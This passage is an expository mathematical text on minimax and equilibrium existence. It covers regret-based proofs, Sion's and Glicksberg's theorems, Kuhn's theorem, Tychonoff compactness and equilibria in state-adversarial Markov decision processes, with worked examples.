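Dividing by η gives Gᵢ − G ≤ ηT + (ln n)/η for every row i, which is the bound. The same argument works for the minimiser with the signs of the payoffs reversed.

Now let x̄ and ȳ be the averages of the learners' mixed strategies over the T rounds. When we add the two regrets, the payoffs that the learners received cancel, because the game is zero-sum. Since u is linear in each player's strategy, Σₜ u(i, yᵗ) equals T·u(i, ȳ), and the minimiser's sums simplify in the same way. What remains is

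(R₁ + R₂)/T = maxᵢ u(i, ȳ) − minⱼ u(x̄, j) = c(ȳ) − g(x̄),

the gap between the ceiling that ȳ imposes and the payoff that x̄ guarantees. If n is the larger of the two players' numbers of pure strategies, the gap is at most 4√((ln n)/T). The payoff u(x̄, ȳ) lies between g(x̄) and c(ȳ), so the averages form an ε-equilibrium with ε = 4√((ln n)/T).

The minimax theorem follows at once. The maxmin is at least g(x̄) and the minmax is at most c(ȳ), so

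0 ≤ minmax − maxmin ≤ 4√((ln n)/T).

The difference in the middle does not depend on T, and the bound on the right tends to zero as T grows, so the difference is zero.

Unlike Brouwer's theorem, this proof gives a method for finding an approximate equilibrium and a bound on the number of rounds it takes. If each player has two strategies and payoffs lie between −1 and 1, about 111,000 rounds are enough for an error of 0.01. With a million strategies each, it takes about 2.2 million rounds, only twenty times as many. The guarantee applies to the learners' average strategies, but their latest strategies need not converge.

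Freund and Schapire paired one learner with an opponent who plays a best response in every round. The opponent can always choose a single column, so after T rounds its average strategy uses at most T columns, however many the game has. Two learners who agree on their algorithms can make the error fall faster than 1/√T. When both follow the rule from *Let's be Honest* (2018), the error falls in proportion to (log m + log n)/T for a game with m rows and n columns.

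The method also extends to some infinite games. *Minimizing Regret on Reflexive Banach Spaces and Learning Nash Equilibria* (Balandat, Krichene and colleagues, 2016) studies zero-sum games with continuous payoffs on compact strategy sets. It proves that if both players' regret per round vanishes, the distributions of their past choices converge to the set of equilibria with probability 1.

### Sion's theorem

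In *On General Minimax Theorems* (1958), Maurice Sion proved that the maxmin and the minmax are equal under much weaker conditions than those of a finite game. His theorem is as follows, with the minimiser's set taken as the compact one.

Let X and Y be nonempty convex subsets of topological vector spaces (spaces, possibly infinite-dimensional, in which addition and scaling are continuous), and let Y be compact. Suppose that

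- for every y, the payoff u(x, y) is quasi-concave and upper semicontinuous in x, which means that for every number c the set of x with u(x, y) ≥ c is convex and closed;
- for every x, the payoff u(x, y) is quasi-convex and lower semicontinuous in y, which means that for every number c the set of y with u(x, y) ≤ c is convex and closed.

Then

supₓ minᵧ u(x, y) = minᵧ supₓ u(x, y).

If X is compact instead of Y, the corresponding equation has a maximum over x and an infimum over y. If both are compact, both players have optimal strategies, and the game has an equilibrium. If only one is compact, the game can have a value but no equilibrium. For example, suppose the maximiser names a number below 1 and receives that number, while the minimiser has only one strategy. The value is 1, but the maximiser has no optimal strategy.

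Von Neumann's theorem is the special case in which X and Y are the simplices of mixed strategies. Both are compact and convex. For a fixed y, the payoff is linear in x, so the set of x satisfying u(x, y) ≥ c is closed and convex. The same is true for y when x is fixed.

Sion used a relative of Brouwer's theorem that rests on Sperner's lemma. Simons reports that mathematicians believed for some time that such a tool was necessary, until Alain Ghouila-Houri in 1966 and Hidetoshi Komiya in 1988 found proofs without it. Komiya's proof uses the fact that a line segment is not the union of two disjoint nonempty closed sets.

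Its main step shows that if, against every y, at least one of the maximiser's strategies x₁ and x₂ earns more than c, then some strategy on the segment between them earns more than c against every y. Suppose that no strategy on the segment does. Because Y is compact, we can pick a number b slightly above c such that against every y either x₁ or x₂ still earns more than b. For each z on the segment, consider the replies y that hold z to at most b. By quasi-concavity, each of these replies also holds x₁ or x₂ to at most b, and by the choice of b it cannot do so to both. The replies to z form a convex set, which cannot be split between two disjoint closed sets, so either they all hold x₁ to at most b or they all hold x₂ to at most b. This sorts the points of the segment into two classes, with x₁ in one and x₂ in the other. Upper semicontinuity makes both classes closed, which is impossible because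 the segment is connected.

The rest of the proof uses compactness. If c is below the minmax, the maximiser has finitely many strategies such that, against any y, at least one of them earns more than c. We can merge two of these into one by applying the main step to the replies against which none of the others earns more than c. Repeating this leaves a single strategy that guarantees more than c. *Sion's minimax theorem and the proximal point algorithm in Hadamard spaces* (2026) extends Komiya's method to certain curved spaces, where only one of the strategy sets needs to be bounded.

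### Beyond zero-sum games

A fixed-point theorem is still useful for games that are not zero-sum, where these arguments fail because the payoffs that cancelled in the zero-sum proof no longer cancel. Suppose the two concert-goers from the earlier example now get nothing for hearing their favourite alone. If they go together, the one whose favourite is playing gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they go separately, both get 0. Over many evenings they go together and alternate between the concerts, so each averages 1.5. Always choosing one's own favourite would have averaged only 1, so neither has any regret. Yet their average strategies are even mixtures, which do not form an equilibrium, because going to one's favourite against an even mixture earns 1, while mixing evenly earns 0.75.

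For games in which players choose from compact, convex sets, the existence of equilibria is as strong as a fixed-point theorem. *Inverse maximum theorems and some consequences* (2022) derives Kakutani's theorem from it. A simpler construction gives Brouwer's. Let f be a continuous map from a compact, convex set C to itself. One player chooses x in C and receives −|x − y|², and the other chooses y in C and receives −|y − f(x)|². Each payoff is continuous, and concave in the player's own choice. The first player's best response is x = y, and the second's is y = f(x). In equilibrium both hold, so x = f(x) and x is a fixed point of f.

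## How does Tychonoff's theorem extend the guarantee to games without a last move?

A game that never ends gives its players infinitely many pure strategies, even if every move is a choice between heads and tails, so the theorems for finite games do not cover it. But if each move has finitely many options and the far future has little effect on the payoffs, long finite games closely approximate the unending one. Tychonoff's theorem, a result from general topology, then guarantees that some sequence of their equilibria converges, and the limit is an equilibrium of the unending game.

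### Policies as infinite lists

A history is everything that a player has observed up to some move, including the player's own earlier actions. A policy is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next action after each history. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) uses the same definition. If a player can make only finitely many observations and take only finitely many actions at each step, there are finitely many histories of each length, so we can number all the histories h₁, h₂, h₃, …. A policy is then an infinite list whose k-th entry is a probability distribution over the actions available at hₖ. Each entry is a point of a simplex, and we can choose the entries independently, so the set of policies is a product of infinitely many simplices.

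Each simplex is compact, but whether the product is compact depends on what it means for two policies to be close. Suppose a player shows a coin in every round, and let the n-th policy show tails in round n and heads in all other rounds. If the distance between two policies is their largest difference at any history, any two of these policies are at distance 1, and no subsequence converges. In the product topology, a sequence of policies converges when its entries at each single history converge. These policies then converge to "always heads", because only one of them shows tails in any round.

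Tychonoff's theorem states that the product of any collection of compact spaces is compact in the product topology. For a countable list, such as a policy, we can prove it with a diagonal argument. Given any sequence of policies, the entries at h₁ lie in a compact simplex, so we can pick a subsequence along which they converge. From it we pick a further subsequence along which the entries at h₂ converge too, then another for h₃, and so on. We then form a diagonal sequence whose k-th member is the k-th member of the k-th subsequence. From its k-th member onwards, the diagonal sequence lies inside the k-th subsequence, so its entries at hₖ converge. This holds for every k, so the diagonal sequence converges at every history. Its limit has a probability distribution at each history, so it is a policy.

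In the countable case we can also describe the product topology by a distance, for example the sum over all k of the difference between two policies at hₖ, multiplied by 1/2ᵏ. (Tychonoff's fixed-point theorem of 1935 is a different result, about continuous maps from a compact, convex set to itself.)

### An adversary that alters observations

Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) used Tychonoff's theorem in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* to prove that an equilibrium exists in an unending game between a reinforcement learning agent and an adversary who alters what the agent observes. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it for what it does. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, in which the agent's action and the current state of the environment determine the reward and the probability of each possible next state.

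Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, added the adversary and called the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process. One of their illustrations is a car that plans its route from satellite positioning and may hit a wall if the reported position is wrong. Each step of the game runs as follows:

1. The adversary sees the true state s and sends the agent a report, chosen from a set B(s) of permitted reports.
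2. The agent sees the report, but not s, and chooses an action.
3. The environment pays a reward and moves to a new state, both according to the true state and the action.

The adversary can mislead the agent but cannot change the environment directly. The agent maximises, and the adversary minimises, the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The game is therefore zero-sum. Zhang and colleagues studied agents that respond only to the latest report. Kaplowitz and colleagues let both players use everything they have observed. The states, actions and reports are finite in number, and chance draws the starting state from a distribution that both players know.

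### From mixtures of plans to policies

A player using a mixed strategy makes one random draw before play, while a player using a policy makes a new draw at every move. The existence proof needs both. Suppose a player shows a coin twice and wins 1 if the two sides agree. "Always heads" and "always tails" both always win, and so does a mixed strategy that picks one of the two at random. But if we average the two plans history by history, we get a policy that tosses a fair coin each time and wins only half the time. The best policies in this game therefore do not form a convex set, so we cannot apply Kakutani's theorem or Sion's theorem directly to policies.

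Kuhn's theorem gives the right conversion for players with perfect recall, who never forget what they have observed or done. Let μ be a mixture over a finite set of plans. After a history h, the matching policy plays action a with probability

μ(plans that make the player's own moves in h and then play a) / μ(plans that make the player's own moves in h).

If the denominator is zero, the player never reaches h and the policy can do anything there. When we multiply these fractions along a course of play, each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving the total probability of the plans that make all the player's moves in that course. The policy therefore gives each outcome the same probability as the mixture, whatever the opponent does. In the coin example, the formula gives a fair first toss followed by a repeat of its result.

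Turning a policy into a mixed strategy is simpler. The player makes all the draws in advance, independently for each history. *Different Strokes in Randomised Strategies* (2022) points out that in an unending game this can require a mixture over infinitely many plans.

Converting a mixed strategy into an equivalent policy requires perfect recall, because a player who has forgotten the result of the first coin flip cannot repeat it. Bonanno (2015), in *Game Theory*, gives a one-player example where the conversion fails for this reason. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) states that every mixed strategy has an equivalent policy if and only if the game has perfect recall.

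### The existence proof

Kaplowitz and colleagues first cut the game off after N steps, so each player has finitely many histories and finitely many plans. With three possible reports and two actions, the agent has 3 + 18 + 108 = 129 histories in the first three steps and 2¹²⁹ plans, or about 7 × 10³⁸, but the proof only requires this number to be finite. The minimax theorem gives an equilibrium in mixed strategies, and Kuhn's theorem turns it into a policy πᴺ for the agent and a policy ρᴺ for the adversary, where N is a label, not a power. Neither player can do better by switching to another policy, since every policy corresponds to some mixture of plans. *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (2025) combines the same two theorems to obtain a value for zero-sum games whose players have only partial information about the state.

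The next step compares the N-step game with the unending one. Let V(π, ρ) be the expected discounted reward over the whole game and Vᴺ(π, ρ) the part from the first N steps. If no reward is larger than R in absolute value, the two differ by at most

RγᴺΣₜγᵗ = Rγᴺ/(1 − γ),

where t runs from 0 to infinity. We call this bound e(N). It holds for all policies at once and tends to zero as N grows. For γ = 0.99 and N = 1,000 it is about 0.0043R, while the total reward can be as large as 100R. The necessary length depends strongly on γ. For γ = 0.999, the bound at 1,000 steps is still about 368R, and it takes some 12,300 steps to bring it down to 0.0043R.

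The bound also implies that V is continuous in the product topology. The N-step payoff Vᴺ is a sum over finitely many courses of play, and the probability of each is a product of finitely many entries of the two policies. Vᴺ is therefore a polynomial in finitely many entries, and so continuous. Since Vᴺ is within e(N) of V and e(N) tends to zero, Vᴺ converges uniformly to V, and a uniform limit of continuous functions is continuous.

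Now extend πᴺ and ρᴺ to the unending game by letting the players do anything at all after step N. Cutting the game off changes each payoff by at most e(N), so for all policies π and ρ

V(π, ρᴺ) − 2e(N) ≤ V(πᴺ, ρᴺ) ≤ V(πᴺ, ρ) + 2e(N).

The pair is a 2e(N)-equilibrium of the unending game. With γ = 0.99, N = 1,000 and rewards between −1 and 1, neither player can gain more than 0.009 by deviating. Such pairs exist for every positive error, so the unending game has a value. We have not yet used compactness.

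Tychonoff's theorem is what turns these approximate equilibria into an exact one. By compactness, some subsequence of the pairs (πᴺ, ρᴺ) converges to a pair of policies (π\*, ρ\*). The arbitrary moves after step N do not affect the limit, because every history lies within the first N steps once N is large enough. As N grows along the subsequence, e(N) tends to zero, and the continuity of V gives

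V(π, ρ\*) ≤ V(π\*, ρ\*) ≤ V(π\*, ρ)

for all π and ρ. This is an equilibrium. The same compactness and continuity argument appears in work on teams of language models by Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DICE*.

The proof does little to help find the equilibrium, because the number of histories grows exponentially with N. Kaplowitz and colleagues also wrote a solver that tightens upper and lower bounds on the value until they nearly meet. On randomly generated games, it took an average of 1.5 seconds for six steps and 52 seconds for eight, and a game of ten steps with four actions at each took about 2,200 seconds. A horizon of 1,000 steps is far out of reach for general games, but games with many equivalent histories are easier. For 12 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the solver needed only about two seconds to put the value between 0.8166 and 0.8169, compared with 0.857 when no adversary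 interferes.

### How the equilibrium depends on the start

An ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards always has a policy that is optimal from every starting state, and Grand-Clément shows that this policy needs neither memory nor randomness. When an adversary alters the observations, there may be no memoryless policy that is optimal from every starting state, as Zhang and colleagues showed with a three-state example. Kaplowitz and colleagues proved that memory does not help.

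| True state | Action a₁ | Action a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| S₁ | stay, reward 0 | move to S₂, reward 1 |
| S₂ | stay, reward 1 | move to S₃, reward 0 |
| S₃ | stay, reward 1 | move to S₁, reward 0 |

In this example, the adversary may report any state at any time, and γ is 0.99. An agent that sees the true state can earn a reward at every step, for a total of 100, by playing a₂ in S₁ and a₁ elsewhere. The adversary can reduce this policy's total reward to zero by reporting S₂ when the state is S₁, and S₁ otherwise, so that the agent always takes the wrong action.

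An agent can protect itself by ignoring the reports. The table below gives the total reward of five such policies. Zhang and colleagues calculated the first three, and the other two follow from the same rewards.

| Policy | From S₁ | From S₂ | From S₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a₁ | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always a₂ | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Each action with probability ½ | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| a₂ once, then always a₁ | 100 | 99 | 0 |
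| a₂ twice, then always a₁ | 99 | 0 | 99 |

Suppose some policy were optimal from every start. It would have to guarantee 100 from S₃, as "always a₁" does, and at least 50 from S₁, as mixing evenly does. Let the game start in S₁ with an adversary who reports truthfully. The agent must play a₂ with positive probability at some step, since a₁ earns nothing in S₁. Before the first such step, it receives only reports of S₁ and plays only a₁. Now let the game start in S₃ with an adversary who reports S₁ every time. The agent receives the same reports, so it stays in S₃ until the same step and then plays a₂ with positive probability. Playing a₂ there loses it a reward, so it earns less than 100 on average from S₃, which contradicts the assumption.

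The existence theorem is consistent with this because it takes the starting distribution as given. If both players know the game starts in S₁, the agent can earn 100 by playing a₂ once and then a₁ forever, whatever the adversary reports. If they know it starts in S₃, the agent can earn 100 by always playing a₁. The two policies differ in their first action, but the adversary can send the same first report in both cases.

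If all three starting states are equally likely, always playing a₁ earns 66.7 on average. An adversary who always reports S₁ prevents the agent from earning more, because the reports then carry no information. The three states remain equally likely whatever the agent does, so a₁ earns 2/3 per step on average and a₂ earns 1/3.

An agent that does not know the starting distribution can still do better than even mixing by choosing with equal probability whether to play a₂ zero, one or two times before switching to a₁ for good. This earns at least 66.3 on average from every start. By Kuhn's theorem, the agent can earn the same with a policy that plays a₂ first with probability 2/3, repeats it with probability ½ after playing a₂ once, and plays a₁ from then on. No policy can guarantee more than 66.7 from every start, because that is the value when the three starts are equally likely.

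### Without discounting

If the game has a fixed last step, Kaplowitz and colleagues' proof works without discounting, since there is no infinite tail of payoffs to bound. Without discounting, the set of policies in an unending game is still compact, but the payoff may not be continuous.

Suppose a player can stop at any step and receives 1 − 1/n for stopping at step n, but nothing for never stopping. The opponent has no choices. No equilibrium exists, as in the game of naming a number below 1. The policies "stop at step n" converge to "never stop" in the product topology, but their payoffs converge to 1 instead of 0, so the payoff is discontinuous. If we multiply the payoff for stopping at step n by 0.99ⁿ, it becomes continuous and a best policy exists. Stopping at step 10 and stopping at step 11 are then the best choices, and each earns about 0.81.

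The long-run average reward is discontinuous for a similar reason. If a player earns 1 for each heads and 0 for each tails, the policy "heads for n rounds, then tails forever" has a long-run average of 0 for every n. These policies converge to "always heads", which has an average of 1. The first N steps have no effect on a long-run average, however large N is, so we cannot approximate it with a finite game that stops after N steps.

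The proof also works without discounting, as long as events after step N can change the total payoff by at most an amount that tends to zero as N grows, whatever policies the players use.

### Uncountably many histories

If observations or actions can take any value in an interval, there are uncountably many histories. By Tychonoff's theorem, the product of the simplices is still compact in the general sense that any collection of open sets covering it has a finite subcollection that also covers it. But no distance function defines the product topology, and a sequence of policies may have no convergent subsequence.

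For example, suppose a player observes a number x between 0 and 1 and then shows heads or tails. Let the n-th policy show heads if the n-th binary digit of x is 1, and tails if it is 0. For any subsequence of these policies, some x has digits that alternate between 0 and 1 in the corresponding places. At that x, the subsequence keeps switching between heads and tails, so it does not converge. We can replace sequences with more general objects called nets, but the limit of a net of policies can be a non-measurable function of x, one so irregular that its expected payoff is undefined.

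Continuity fails as well. Let x be uniformly distributed, and let the player earn 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A policy that shows heads at finitely many values of x and tails everywhere else earns 0 on average, because x takes one of those values with probability zero. For any finite set of histories, some policy of this kind agrees with "always heads" on the whole set. Such policies therefore come arbitrarily close to "always heads" in the product topology, although "always heads" earns 1.

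Some games of this kind have no equilibrium, so these difficulties are not just a flaw of the product topology. Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck (2026), in *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games*, give an example with two players, Ann and Bob. Ann chooses a number a between 0 and 1 while Bob secretly chooses b, which is 0 or 1. Ann then observes the product ab and guesses b. She loses a, and if her guess is wrong, she loses another 1 and Bob gains 1.

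Any positive a reveals b, so Ann can guess correctly and lose as little as she likes. But at a = 0 the product is always 0 and she learns nothing. She can always do better by choosing a smaller positive number, but not by choosing zero, so no equilibrium exists. The game is not zero-sum, because Bob does not receive a. If he did, it would be zero-sum with value 0, but there would still be no equilibrium because no strategy of Ann's attains that value. The payoffs are continuous in a, b and the guess, but Ann's information jumps from complete to none when a reaches zero.

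Greinecker and colleagues restore existence by requiring information to change continuously too. In their games, each player's signals are noisy, with a probability density that varies continuously with the earlier actions. If Ann observed ab with such noise, she would learn almost nothing about b when a is very small. The condition excludes games in which players observe an opponent's choice from a continuum exactly. Greinecker and colleagues represent each policy by a single probability measure over the player's signals and actions, instead of the list of action distributions. Under a suitable notion of convergence, the set of these measures is compact and has a distance, so sequences again have convergent subsequences. Every limit comes from a measurable policy.

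## How does Glicksberg's theorem cover a continuum of strategies?

In many games a move can take any value in a continuous range, such as a price, an angle or a time to act. Glicksberg's theorem of 1952 guarantees a mixed-strategy equilibrium for every game with finitely many players, compact sets of pure strategies and continuous payoffs. Nash's theorem is the special case in which the sets are finite, since every finite set is compact and every payoff on it is continuous. The proof follows Nash's argument from best responses, with the new step of defining closeness between mixed strategies so that the set of mixed strategies is compact and the expected payoff is continuous.

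### A game of distance

Suppose that each player picks a number from 0 to 1 and the minimiser pays the maximiser the square of the distance between the two numbers:

u(x, y) = (x − y)².

With pure strategies, the maximiser can guarantee only 0, because the minimiser can answer any x with y = x. The minimiser's best pure strategy is y = ½, which limits the payoff to ¼. Because the pure maxmin (0) and the pure minmax (¼) differ, the game has no pure equilibrium.

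Now let the maximiser choose 0 or 1 with equal chance. Against any y the expected payoff is

½y² + ½(1 − y)² = ¼ + (y − ½)²,

which is never below ¼. The minimiser can still impose the ceiling ¼ with y = ½, so the value is ¼ and the two strategies form an equilibrium.

This equilibrium is unique. If the maximiser's mixture has mean m, the minimiser's expected loss from choosing y is (y − m)² plus the variance of the mixture, which y does not affect. The minimiser's only best response is therefore y = m. If m were below ½, the maximiser's only best response to y = m would be x = 1, so m would be 1, a contradiction. The same argument rules out an m above ½. So m = y = ½, and the maximiser uses only the points farthest from ½, which are 0 and 1. They must be equally likely for the mean to be ½.

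*Games with Continuous, Convex Pay-Off* (Bohnenblust, Karlin and Shapley, 1949) solved a family of such games, in which the payoff is a strictly convex function f of y − x that is smaller at 0 than at −1 and 1. The minimiser plays the number a at which f(a) = f(a − 1), and the maximiser again mixes 0 and 1. For example, suppose the payoff is (y − x)² when y is above x and four times that when y is below x. The minimiser then chooses ⅔, the maximiser plays 0 with probability ⅔ and 1 with probability ⅓, and the value is 4/9. The minimiser need not mix because, with a convex payoff, replacing a mixture by its average never raises the expected payoff.

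Other continuous games have more complicated solutions. Bohnenblust and colleagues mention a game on the unit square, found by David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick, in which each player's only optimal strategy mixes over the whole interval from 0 to 1. A general theorem therefore has to allow mixtures over infinitely many points.

### Mixed strategies as probability measures

A probability measure μ on a set X of pure strategies gives a probability to every Borel subset of X. When X is an interval, the Borel sets include all single points and all subintervals. X itself has probability 1, and the probability of a union of countably many disjoint Borel sets is the sum of their probabilities. The pure strategy x corresponds to the measure δₓ, which puts probability 1 on x. The support of a measure is the smallest closed set that has probability 1. *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria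 in Continuous Games* (2020) classifies mixed strategies by whether their support is one point, finitely many points or infinitely many. The uniform distribution on [0, 1] has the whole interval as its support, although each single number has probability 0.

If the maximiser plays μ and the minimiser plays ν, the expected payoff is

U(μ, ν) = ∫∫ u(x, y) dμ(x) dν(y),

which is linear in each player's own measure, as in a finite game.

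A continuous payoff hardly changes when a player switches from 0 to 0.001, so our notion of closeness between measures should count these two strategies as close. Requiring the probabilities of every set to be close is too strict. Let the n-th strategy be to play 1/n for certain. The numbers 1/n tend to 0, yet the set {0} has probability 0 under every one of these strategies and probability 1 under δ₀, the strategy of playing 0 for certain.

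Weak convergence solves this by comparing averages. A sequence μₙ converges weakly to μ if

∫ g dμₙ → ∫ g dμ

for every continuous function g on X. The measures δ₁/ₙ (certainty of 1/n) converge weakly to δ₀ because g(1/n) tends to g(0). If the n-th strategy instead picks one of 1/n, 2/n, …, 1 with equal chance, the averages of g are the sums that define its integral, and the strategies converge weakly to the uniform distribution. Finite mixtures can thus converge to a strategy that no finite mixture equals.

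### Why the set of measures is compact

Let X = [0, 1]. There are countably many polynomials with rational coefficients. We describe a probability measure μ on X by its averages v(p) = ∫ p dμ, one for each such polynomial p. Each v(p) lies between −‖p‖ and ‖p‖, where ‖p‖ is the largest absolute value of p on X. Each measure is therefore a point in a product of countably many closed intervals, which is compact by Tychonoff's theorem.

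Most points of the product do not come from measures. Peng and Peng (2026), in *The Reverse Mathematics of Mixed Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games*, single out the ones that do by four conditions:

v(1) = 1,  v(p + q) = v(p) + v(q),  v(cp) = c·v(p),  |v(p)| ≤ ‖p‖,

for all p and q in the list and all rational numbers c. Each condition involves at most three coordinates and remains true in the limit, so the points that satisfy all of them form a closed subset of the product. A closed subset of a compact set is compact.

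Every measure satisfies the conditions. Conversely, any solution v comes from a measure. Polynomials with rational coefficients can approximate any continuous function g as closely as we like across the whole interval. By the last condition, the numbers v(p) converge as the polynomials approach g, so we can define v(g) as their limit. This average is never negative for a function that is never negative. If g lies between 0 and M, then so does M − g, and

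M − v(g) = v(M − g) ≤ M,

which gives v(g) ≥ 0. By the Riesz representation theorem, a linear rule of this kind with v(1) = 1 is the average with respect to exactly one probability measure.

Convergence in the product means that the average of each polynomial converges. By the same approximation, the average of every continuous function then converges, which is weak convergence. Every sequence of mixed strategies on the interval therefore has a subsequence that converges weakly to a mixed strategy. The argument works on any compact metric space with a suitable countable family of functions in place of the polynomials. Glicksberg's theorem also covers compact Hausdorff spaces, whose topology may not come from a metric, so nets replace sequences.

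### Why the expected payoff is continuous

Suppose μₙ converges weakly to μ and νₙ to ν. For a fixed y, u(x, y) is a continuous function of x alone, so weak convergence gives U(μₙ, δᵧ) → U(μ, δᵧ). But we need U(μₙ, νₙ) → U(μ, ν), where both players' strategies change at once.

By the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, for every ε > 0 there is a finite sum of products

s(x, y) = p₁(x)q₁(y) + … + pₘ(x)qₘ(y)

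of continuous functions that differs from u by at most ε everywhere. Since the players draw independently, the expected value of each product is the product of two averages, ∫ pₖ dμₙ and ∫ qₖ dνₙ. Both averages converge, so the expected value of s converges. The expected value of u is always within ε of it, and ε can be as small as we like, so U(μₙ, νₙ) converges to U(μ, ν). In the game of distance no approximation is necessary, because u is already such a sum, x² − 2xy + y².

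Since U is continuous and the set of measures is compact, every strategy has a best response. The sets of best responses are convex and the best-response map has a closed graph, for the same reasons as in a finite game. The only obstacle to applying Kakutani's theorem is that the set of measures is infinite-dimensional.

### Glicksberg's proof

Glicksberg removed this restriction. Let S be a nonempty, compact, convex subset of a locally convex Hausdorff space, and let φ assign to each point of S a nonempty, convex subset of S. If φ has a closed graph, it has a fixed point. A locally convex space is a vector space with a notion of closeness in which each point has arbitrarily small convex neighbourhoods. It is Hausdorff if any two distinct points have neighbourhoods that do not overlap.

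For games on the interval, we can use an actual distance. We scale the polynomials in the list so that none exceeds 1 in absolute value, and define the distance between measures μ and μ′ as the sum over k of |∫ pₖ dμ − ∫ pₖ dμ′|/2ᵏ. Balls in this distance are convex. Let S be the set of all pairs z = (μ, ν), where the distance between two pairs is the sum of the distances in each coordinate, and let φ(z) be the set of pairs of best responses to z. The proof then goes as follows for any radius r > 0.

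1. Because S is compact, it contains finitely many pairs z₁, …, zₙ such that every pair in S is within r of one of them.
2. Let H be the set of all weighted averages of z₁, …, zₙ. It is compact, convex and finite-dimensional.
3. Let φᵣ(z) be the set of points of H that are within r of some best response to z. It is nonempty, because z has a best response w in S and some zᵢ is within r of w. It is convex, because φ(z) and the balls are convex.
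4. The graph of φᵣ is closed. If points aₙ of φᵣ(zₙ) converge to a while zₙ converges to z, each aₙ is within r of a best response wₙ to zₙ. Some subsequence of the wₙ converges to a point w, which is a best response to z because φ has a closed graph, and a is within r of w.
5. By Kakutani's theorem, φᵣ has a fixed point zᵣ. This pair is within r of a best response wᵣ to itself.

Finally, we let r shrink to zero. Along some sequence of radii, the pairs zᵣ converge to a pair z. The pairs wᵣ converge to z too, because each wᵣ is at most r away from zᵣ. The graph of φ is closed, so z is a best response to itself and therefore an equilibrium. In a general locally convex space, Glicksberg uses convex neighbourhoods of zero instead of balls and a cluster point instead of the limit of a sequence.

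Each point of the set H averages the pairs z₁, …, zₙ with a single set of weights. The two players' mixtures therefore cannot vary separately within H, so H does not describe a smaller game. Kakutani's theorem still applies to H because it requires only a convex set and a suitable map.

Glicksberg adds that an equilibrium still exists if a player is restricted to a closed, convex set of mixed strategies. In the game of distance, suppose the maximiser's number may be at most ¼ on average. The set of strategies that meet this limit is closed under weak convergence, because the mean is the average of a continuous function. In equilibrium the maximiser plays 1 with probability ¼ and 0 otherwise, the minimiser plays ¼, and the value falls from ¼ to 3/16.

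### Tychonoff's and Fan's theorems

In *Ein Fixpunktsatz* (1935), Tychonoff had already extended Brouwer's theorem in the same way by proving that every continuous map from a nonempty, compact, convex subset of a locally convex Hausdorff space to itself has a fixed point. Glicksberg's theorem includes this result as the case in which each φ(z) is a single point, just as Kakutani's includes Brouwer's.

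| | Finite-dimensional spaces | Locally convex spaces |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous maps | Brouwer | Tychonoff, 1935 |
| Set-valued maps with a closed graph | Kakutani, 1941 | Fan and Glicksberg, 1952 |

*Fixed Point Theorems in Locally Convex Spaces* (Cobzaş, 2006) lists two intermediate results: Juliusz Schauder's version of Brouwer's theorem for normed spaces, and Bohnenblust and Karlin's version of Kakutani's theorem for Banach spaces (complete normed spaces). Glicksberg took his method from Bohnenblust and Karlin. He remarks that the set-valued map φᵣ is useful even for proving Tychonoff's theorem, where it seems simpler to him than the usual approximation by an ordinary continuous map.

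Cobzaş goes in the opposite direction and derives the set-valued theorem from Tychonoff's. In the notation above, choose the points z₁, …, zₙ so that every point of S is less than r away from one of them, pick a best response yᵢ to each zᵢ, and define

f(z) = Σᵢ wᵢ(z)yᵢ,  where wᵢ(z) = max(0, r − d(z, zᵢ)) / Σⱼ max(0, r − d(z, zⱼ)).

The weights change continuously with z, and only the points zᵢ less than r away from z have positive weight. By Tychonoff's theorem, f has a fixed point, and this point is a weighted average of best responses to points near it. As r shrinks, some sequence of these fixed points converges to a fixed point of φ. A similar argument derives Kakutani's theorem from Brouwer's in finite dimensions, using small triangles instead of these weights.

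Ky Fan published the same extension of Kakutani's theorem in *Fixed-point and Minimax Theorems in Locally Convex Topological Linear Spaces* (1952), and later papers such as *Existence and Hadamard well-posedness* call it the Kakutani–Fan–Glicksberg theorem. According to Park, Fan used it to generalise a lemma that von Neumann had published in 1937. The lemma concerns two closed sets M and N of pairs (x, y), where x and y each come from a compact, convex set. If the set of y with (x, y) in M is nonempty and convex for every x, and the set of x with (x, y) in N is nonempty and convex for every y, then M and N have a pair in common.

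To apply the lemma to a game, let M be the set of strategy pairs in which the minimiser's strategy is a best response, and let N be the set in which the maximiser's is. Any pair in both sets is an equilibrium. Cobzaş also derives the fixed-point theorem from the lemma by taking M to be the graph of φ and N to be the set of all pairs (z, z).

### A proof from finite games

Once we know that the set of measures is compact and the payoff continuous, we can avoid infinite-dimensional fixed-point theorems altogether. Peng and Peng prove the existence of equilibria from Nash's theorem for finite games and compactness. A pair (μ, ν) is an equilibrium of a zero-sum game if it satisfies

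U(μ, ν) ≥ U(δₓ, ν) for every x,

U(μ, ν) ≤ U(μ, δᵧ) for every y.

As in a finite game, we only need to check pure deviations. Each deviation gives an inequality between two continuous functions of (μ, ν), so the pairs that satisfy it form a closed subset of the compact set of all pairs.

Any finite set of these inequalities involves only finitely many deviations x₁, …, xₘ and y₁, …, yₙ. (If a player's list is empty, we add any one strategy to it.) The finite game in which the players may use only these strategies has a mixed equilibrium. This equilibrium is also a pair of measures in the original game, and it satisfies every inequality in the set, though it may violate others.

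Because the set of pairs is compact, some pair satisfies all the inequalities at once and is therefore an equilibrium. Otherwise every pair would violate at least one inequality. The pairs that violate a given inequality form an open set, so these open sets would together cover the whole set of pairs, and by compactness finitely many of them would cover it too. No pair could then satisfy the corresponding finitely many inequalities, but we have just found one that does.

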